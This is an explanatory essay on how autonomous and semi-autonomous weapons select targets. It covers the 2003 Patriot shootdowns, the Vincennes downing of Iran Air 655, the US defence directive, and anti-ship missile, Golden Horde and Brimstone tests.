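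In Iraq, whoever designated the areas for Patriot to defend had in effect given a low value to missiles landing elsewhere. That is sensible for empty desert, but a value can go out of date, as the entry for the school at Minab did. If a unit camped overnight in a place the planners had listed as empty, the software would keep treating a missile aimed there as harmless until someone changed the map.

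The textbook formula also assumes that every target is a real threat. It doesn't count the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft, so firing a spare interceptor always scores better than holding fire. Suppose a track is 60 per cent likely to be an enemy that would do 10 units of harm, and destroying a friend would do 20. Holding fire has an expected harm of 6. Firing one interceptor with a 0.7 chance of hitting has an expected harm of 7.4, of which 1.8 comes from possibly missing an enemy and 5.6 from possibly destroying a friend. If the chance of an enemy rises to 80 per cent, the expected harm is 8 for holding fire and 5.2 for firing. Misclassifying the track can therefore do more damage than assigning interceptors to targets poorly.

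### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent a friend-or-foe signal and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired a missile that killed both men in the Tornado.

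The British inquiry found that the Tornado's descent had met the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. Those criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on many such missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, since the aircraft's path was about to change.

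The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted signal but had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew saw less of the surrounding airspace than it should have. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

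After this, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. That precaution failed in April. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". But the officer's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found an American F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

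According to a *Washington Post* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the official summary said operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. On that account, people and software selected the jet but misidentified it. In Hawley's account, they selected something that didn't exist, and nobody selected the jet. His version better explains how an order to get ready became an attack, though ten years earlier he too had described the jet as misclassified.

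*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) shows that the army had reason to expect such errors. Operational tests had revealed that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not include these warnings. The crews' organisation encouraged "trusting the system without question", which makes automation bias likely.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defence, pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. As with Lavender's list and the drone signatures, rare errors can make up a large share of the targets when genuine targets are even rarer. The panel recommended giving operators more control,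 repairing the encrypted friend-or-foe system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The Air Force responded by taking away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring its own commanders to authorise each engagement. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask for authorisation, but no more of them arrived during the campaign.

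### The USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

In the Tornado case, the crew acted on a false classification by the computer. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an American cruiser had misread accurate data from its computer.

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai and had left 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* destroyed it with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

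The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's recordings with the crew's reports.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-or-foe reply | An open code used by civilian aircraft, throughout the flight | A brief military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | Climbing through about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, at 7,800 feet in a later report |
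| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots in the same report |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide civilian airway | Off the centreline, and apparently turning to attack |

The false code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that read friend-or-foe replies did not follow the airliner automatically and stayed pointed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried another aircraft's reply to the ship. Once the operator announced an F-14, others interpreted later information to fit that identification. One man repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The large screen in front of the captain could not display live altitude.

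Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no answer, probably because the airliner's pilots were busy on other frequencies. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away before turning the firing key.

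People selected this target by any definition. An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" in Aegis, and the crew then changed the label to F-14. Aegis was not designed to recognise types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not judge a contact's size. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because of its course relative to his ship and the absence of fighter radar signals. Two of his crew identified it as a regular passenger flight.

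Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), the former deputy secretary of defence Robert Work similarly suggested that better automated processing might have prevented the disaster. Software that showed the captain the correct height would have removed one reason to shoot.

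A program could have selected the airliner without misreading anything. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that even without the F-14 label, the captain would have had to assume that the unidentified aircraft was hostile. It had in fact taken off from a field that fighters used, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings, and a program might have counted those facts as marks of an attacker. General George Crist, the regional commander, gave more weight to the false reports and thought the last one, of a rapid descent, may have been pivotal.

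Crowe wanted ships operating near airliners to formalise "target designation" and have senior officers confirm important reports. Fogarty proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume its aircraft harmless only if they crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet, with separate arrangements for helicopters and small aircraft. Air traffic controllers had cleared Flight 655 to 14,000 feet, so that rule would have left it under suspicion throughout its flight. Crist rejected the proposal because an international aviation body was already dealing with the matter.

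Ships still misidentify aircraft. During a Houthi attack on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 after mistaking it for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected and survived.

### Why American policy treats defence differently

These systems are autonomous in automatic mode, but the Department of Defense's directive exempts new supervised defences from the senior review. The exemption covers intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed bases, ships and vehicles. A saturation attack involves too many weapons for people to handle one by one.

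Speed is the most obvious justification. If a crew has ten seconds to stop a missile, requiring human approval could mean losing the ship. The target's approach is also evidence that it is a threat, and if the defence covers a small area, people can keep friendly aircraft out of it or switch to manual control when they can't. Although Hawley criticised Patriot, he accepted that defending against large missile attacks requires a high level of automation.

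The safeguards are weaker than they appear. Limiting the exemption to equipment does not protect people inside that equipment, such as pilots. Software can also mistake an aircraft for a missile, as happened with the Tornado. The directive defines operator-supervised weapons as ones designed to let operators step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". But a crew with a minute to act may have no evidence except the classification it is supposed to check.

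Most of the justification no longer applies when a weapon searches for targets. A lorry driving along its own side's road hasn't shown hostility by approaching anyone, and the attacker can often wait for better information without being hit. Work notes that American officials declined to field the LOCAAS, a weapon that searches for targets, because they feared it would attack the wrong things, especially if it searched more widely or for longer.

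The distinction between defence and attack can still be hard to draw. An army might describe a drone that hunts rocket launchers as part of its base's defences, since the launchers could fire at the base. The exemption allows a networked weapon to operate away from the base it protects, but only to intercept an attack, and a parked launcher has not begun one. A drone built to find and destroy that launcher by itself would need the senior review.

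## Missiles and bombs that choose among the targets they find

A ship's defences choose among objects already approaching. An attacking missile may instead fly for an hour to where its target should be and find several objects that could be the target. If other missiles arrive too, they may have to divide the targets among themselves.

### Finding one ship among several

The American company Lockheed Martin makes the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile to attack warships from far away, even when jamming has cut it off from the crew that launched it. In a 2013 test off southern California, a B-1 bomber's crew directed an experimental version for the first half of its flight. The missile then broke off contact, "decided which of three ships to attack" and hit an unmanned freighter, according to Markoff (2014) in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*.

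Scharre disagrees that such a missile decides which ship to attack. *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, describes a Lockheed Martin video of how the missile should work. In the video, a satellite reports the positions of enemy ships to a person, who authorises attacks on specific ships, including a cruiser. The cruiser keeps moving after launch, so by the time a missile arrives, it could be anywhere in an "area of uncertainty" that contains several objects. The missile's sensors examine these objects, and its computer confirms which one is the cruiser. Scharre concludes that a person chose the ship and the missile only recognised it.

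The area the missile must search grows quickly with range. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) gives a range of 200 to 300 miles for one version of the missile and about 1,000 miles for the newest, the C-3. If the missile flies at 550 miles an hour and the cruiser can sail at 35, then after a 300-mile flight the cruiser could be anywhere within 19 miles of its last known position, an area of about 1,100 square miles. After 1,000 miles, the area is about 12,700 square miles. The missile then has about 11 times as much sea to search, and probably more ships to tell apart.

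At launch, the crew can designate the cruiser by location and description. The location becomes less useful during the flight, so the missile relies more on the description. The C-3 can exchange information with military satellites, and if an updated position got through the jamming, it would shrink the search area again.

### Match scores and thresholds

The missile stores a description of the cruiser as a set of features, such as its radar signals and infrared appearance. The onboard computer scores each ship against these features. In an invented example, the missile examines three ships in turn, and they score 0.62, 0.81 and 0.88. The third is the cruiser that the crew chose. The table shows which ship the missile would attack under each of four possible rules.

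| Rule | All three ships are present | The cruiser has left |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the first ship that scores at least 0.80 | The second ship | The second ship |
| Attack the highest-scoring ship, if it scores at least 0.80 | The cruiser | The second ship |
| The same, but only if it leads the next ship by at least 0.10 | None | The second ship |
| Attack the first ship that scores at least 0.90 | None | None |

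Under the "first match" rule in the top row, the missile hits the wrong ship even though the right one is there. This rule is faster, because a missile under fire doesn't have to inspect every ship before attacking. Under the "best match" rule in the second row, the missile attacks the cruiser when it is there, but attacks another ship if the cruiser has left. In this example, requiring the best match to have a clear lead over the next prevents the attack on the cruiser, because the second ship looks too similar, but allows an attack on the second ship once the cruiser has gone.

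Only the strictest threshold prevents an attack on the second ship in both situations, but it also prevents an attack on the cruiser. Rain or the viewing angle might have lowered the cruiser's score to 0.88. A high score also doesn't give the probability that a ship is the intended target. If another ship built to the same plans also scored 0.88, the missile would have no basis for choosing between them.

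Nearby objects can help a weapon identify its target. *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors* (Britton, Manchanda and Salmond, 2005) described a method that QinetiQ had developed for Britain's Ministry of Defence. More conventional weapons judged each object separately as their sensors came across it, much like the "first match" rule. QinetiQ's method gives the weapon a map of the target and the objects around it, listing features such as position and size and how uncertain each measurement is. When the weapon arrives, it makes its own map of the whole area and calculates which object is most likely the target. In an example with several vehicles, including a tank and a Scud missile launcher, the method correctly picked out the designated anti-aircraft vehicle.

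Britton and colleagues expected rules of engagement to change a weapon's task from "engage a valid target" to "engage the nominated target". The tank would have satisfied the first instruction but not the second. Their method also produces a confidence measure, so commanders could require a better match in some places than in others. That would partly address Sari's concern about a weapon that applies the same threshold beside a hospital as in a desert.

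The method requires a sensor with a longer range, because the weapon must see the whole area before it chooses. If the target is moving, the weapon also needs a new map late in the flight. The target may leave the search area if the map arrives too early, and the weapon may already have flown past if the map arrives too late. The basic method assumes that the target appears on both maps. Britton and colleagues thought software could work out a missing target's position from the other objects, but considered the added complexity undesirable. A cruiser that has left the area would therefore be a difficult case for this method too.

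### Why the Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped develop the anti-ship missile. Its *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype* (2013) described the aim as an "autonomous" missile. A later DARPA page, *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile*, calls it "semi-autonomous". The missile itself may not have changed, since "autonomous" could have referred only to navigation.

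Gubrud asked officials at a DARPA robotics contest in December 2013 whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, which would have made it subject to senior review. They did not answer, but Markoff later got confirmation that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud objected that nobody had explained what the missile would have to do to count as autonomous. It could already search for an enemy fleet, identify one ship among others and plan its final approach while out of contact with people.

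He also thought the label directed attention to the wrong weapons. In an email published by Etopia News (2015), he wrote that a race to build autonomous weapons had already begun, consisting "almost entirely" of weapons the directive would call semi-autonomous. Rules that covered only weapons labeled autonomous would miss nearly all of them. His proposed ban on weapons that search for their targets would have included the anti-ship missile.

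The Pentagon's label is consistent with its directive if a person chooses a particular ship and the missile is intended to attack only that one. An older missile, the US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, in service in the 1980s, flew towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached. Even so, Work counts it as an autonomous weapon that searched for groups or classes of targets.

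Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, explains that the navy had no good way to locate targets for the Tomahawk, and that it would have been a homing missile if crews had known where to aim it. The two missiles therefore differ partly in what their crews know. The newer missile must also distinguish the chosen cruiser from similar ships. If it can't, it searches for a type of ship even though its crew has a particular one in mind.

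This ability matters more when the target's location is less precise, because the missile must then rely more on the target's description. According to NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, semi-autonomous guidance lets the missile use "less-precise target cueing data to pinpoint specific targets". Lockheed Martin's video shows the missile succeeding when the cruiser is present. A more revealing test would remove the designated ship before the missile arrived and leave similar ships in the area, to see whether the missile attacked one of them.

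### The Golden Horde bomb tests

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested bombs that shared information and divided targets among themselves. A mission planner loaded rules of engagement into each bomb before the flight. The bombs also carried a list of approved "plays", group behaviours that the software can switch on or off when certain conditions arise.

In mid-December 2020, an F-16 dropped two Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, according to McRell (2021), in *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs*. The bombs established communication with each other, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The seekers could home in on jammers, but the planner's rules gave other targets a higher priority, so the bombs skipped the jammer and identified the two highest-priority targets.

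The bombs hit neither target. The software had ranked the targets as intended, but *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2021) reports that someone had loaded it incorrectly, so the new target locations never reached the bombs' navigation systems. Both bombs flew instead to a failsafe location that people had set in advance.

The next two tests went better. The table below draws on the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* and *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021).

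| Test | Bombs | New information in flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 2 | The bombs detected a jammer | They ranked two other targets above it but flew to the failsafe location |
| February 2021 | 4 | The bombs identified a "pop-up" target | They assigned themselves to several targets and struck at coordinated times |
| May 2021 | 6 | A ground station sent a new high-priority target | Two bombs struck one location together, and two others made a coordinated attack on two targets |

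The Air Force Research Laboratory called the weapons semi-autonomous because they followed predefined rules and used only approved plays. The directive uses a different test, since a Harpy also follows rules that people load beforehand and is still autonomous.

The label could still be correct if planners had selected every target the bombs were allowed to attack, because the bombs would then only have been ranking approved targets. The pop-up target in February raises more doubt. If planners had listed it as a possible target, the bombs were choosing from the planners' list, but if planners had described only the kind of thing to attack, the bombs selected it. In May, the new target came from outside the group of bombs, so a person on the ground had a chance to select it.

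DARPA's CODE programme for cooperating drones raised the same issue. In one video that Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes, the drones search an area for anti-aircraft guns and a person approves each strike. In another, a person chose the main target before launch, but an unexpected high-priority target appears. One team of drones diverts to attack it under human supervision, without asking for permission, while the other team continues to the main target. Scharre calls the drones semi-autonomous for the main target and supervised autonomous weapons for the unexpected one.

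A weapon might not need a fast connection to get a person's permission to attack. Scharre calculates that the 50-kilobit-per-second link in CODE's specifications could send a recognisable picture of a military vehicle every two or three seconds. A person would still need time to examine each picture, and the link would have to keep working despite jamming.

### Three Brimstones and five boats

Brimstone is a British air-launched missile used mainly against vehicles. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016), its designers intended it for a Cold War battlefield, where a crew could fire in the general direction of the enemy and rely on the missile to find tanks. The Royal Air Force, quoted in Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile that arms RAF Typhoons*, describes two ways to use it. In direct mode, the pilot selects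 a target through a sight. In indirect mode, the crew launches the missile when the targets and their positions aren't visible from the aircraft.

The manufacturer, MBDA, tested a salvo on 29 May 2013 against five boats approaching in a simulated attack. The crew pushed a button once to fire three missiles in less than a second from a platform off western Scotland. The missiles found their own targets and hit the three leading boats, one of which was travelling at about 20 knots. In its announcement, reprinted in Al Defaiya's *MBDA's Brimstone Missile Destroys Multiple Attack Craft* (2013), MBDA advertised that nobody had needed to "laboriously designate each target".

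It isn't clear from the announcement how the missiles avoided choosing the same boat. If each had picked one of the five at random, the chance of hitting three different boats would have been 48 per cent, and the chance of hitting exactly the leading three about 5 per cent. One trial isn't enough to establish the rule, but the result suggests that something other than luck spread the missiles out. The designers might, for example, have given each missile a different part of the area to search.

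Whoever fired the missiles selected five boats as a group, and the missiles determined which three to hit. Under the American directive this would probably be a semi-autonomous attack, since five boats in one formation are a discrete group. If the crew had fired the same missiles in indirect mode to hit any tanks the missiles found beyond a hill, the crew would have selected only a class of target in an area.

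In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States used a weapon that divides a group in much the same way, the CBU-105. An aircraft drops this canister over a group of vehicles, and it releases 40 small munitions that each search for an armoured vehicle. Work writes that each munition "selects" a target within the group. He uses the same verb for the person's choice of the group, and explains that the Pentagon regards the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person has made that choice. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a person must have a particular group in mind because the munitions fly too briefly to search several kilometres of ground.

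### The cancelled Low Cost Autonomous Attack System

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small missile meant to search a much wider area. The US Air Force began developing it after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers, which fired and then quickly moved away. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy any target that matched its library.

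The weapon's sensor used a laser to build a three-dimensional picture of each object. The programme's manager told Barela (1996), in *Anti-armor Einstein*, that an aircraft could carry up to 192 of these weapons. The software would distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones and identify their type, including the kind of tank. It would then choose how the warhead should explode, and the weapon would destroy itself if it found no target. Barela also described the weapon as establishing that a vehicle belonged to the enemy, but a vehicle's shape alone can't show whose side it is on.

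In one early flight, an unpowered version picked a Scud launcher from an array of tanks, as Warwick reported for Flight International. If the launcher was the only type it was looking for, the weapon may only have had to recognize it. If its library also contained tanks, it had chosen a more important type over a less important one. In that case, people would have set the ranking, but the weapon would have applied it to vehicles that nobody had selected individually.

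A radio link to an operator could have eased officials' fear that the weapon would attack the wrong things, but Work notes that it would have added cost and given an enemy another weakness to exploit. Lockheed Martin tested such a link in October 2005. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the weapon flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and used its sensor to find, identify and report targets, with an operator in the loop. Gubrud dates the programme's cancellation to the same year and attributes it to concerns about reliability, controllability and legality.

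### Three kinds of prioritisation

These weapons carry out three kinds of prioritisation, all of which could use the same software. Suppose a drone with two missiles finds ten tanks in a valley. It always attacks the two nearest the road, because its designers expect those to escape first. An operator could have given it any of the instructions below.

| Instruction and kind of prioritisation | Why the drone's choice is not a selection | Why it is a selection |
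|---|---|---|
| "Attack these five tanks", each marked by the operator: **ranking selected targets** | The operator has already decided to attack all five | With only two missiles, the ranking determines whose tanks are hit |
| "Attack this column of ten": **choosing within an approved group** | The operator selected the column and accepted an attack on any tank in it | Nobody chose these two tanks over the other eight |
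| "Attack any tank in the valley": **choosing within a class** | The operator selected the class, and the drone only finds examples of it | Nobody had chosen these tanks or perhaps even known they were there |

Under the American directive, only the last instruction seems to leave selection to the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher's wording allows an operator to select a category of targets, so someone who accepts it could say that the operator made the selection in all three cases.

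International law uses the word differently. Sari reads "selecting" in article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol as choosing among alternatives, so ranking five approved tanks clearly counts as selection. A rule that always prefers the tank nearest the road could breach that article, even if a person had approved every tank on the list, because it could choose a tank beside a bus full of civilians over an equally valuable one in the open.

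Both uses of the word are reasonable because they concern different mistakes. If a person has checked all five tanks, a poor ranking can waste a missile or endanger people nearby, but it can't add a sixth vehicle to the list. If the operator approves a column, a vehicle that joins it later may become a target unchecked. An instruction to attack any tank in the valley puts at risk everything there that the software might mistake for a tank.

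The number of missiles also affects how much the drone chooses. If it had five missiles for the five marked tanks, its ranking would affect only the order of attack. If it had ten for the column, it would no longer have to choose between the tanks. Extra missiles would remove the need to prioritise targets, but a drone with permission to attack any tank would still have a choice to make, because it would have to identify which objects were tanks.

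### Collaborative weapons up to 2026

The air force did not plan to put Golden Horde's technology into the bombs it had tested. It cancelled flights with cooperating decoys and moved the programme to a simulation called the Colosseum, where real weapons could work with virtual copies.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force orders artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled anti-ship missiles with imaging infrared sensors* (2025) reported a $45.9 million order for the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. The magazine described the missile as capable of autonomous targeting and coordinated swarm attacks on high-value ships under jamming. The newer C-3 version uses AI to tell targets apart and coordinate attacks. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2025) lists a "fire-and-forget" mode for attacking several targets at once, along with two laser-guided modes.

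"Coordinated" could refer to any of the three kinds of prioritisation. Suppose a crew assigns four missiles to a cruiser and two to a destroyer, and the ships' defences shoot down three of the first four. One of the missiles meant for the destroyer could switch to the cruiser, re-ranking targets that people had already selected. Work expected collaborative weapons to make up for losses in this way. If the missiles instead found an aircraft carrier and attacked it because carriers ranked highest in their software, they would have selected a ship that nobody had chosen.

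Drones that attack together do not necessarily coordinate. The six or so Molniya drones that flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 transmitted no radio signals, so they could not have divided up targets by radio. Their operators could have assigned them different targets before launch, or each drone could have chosen independently, in which case several might have attacked the same propane tank.
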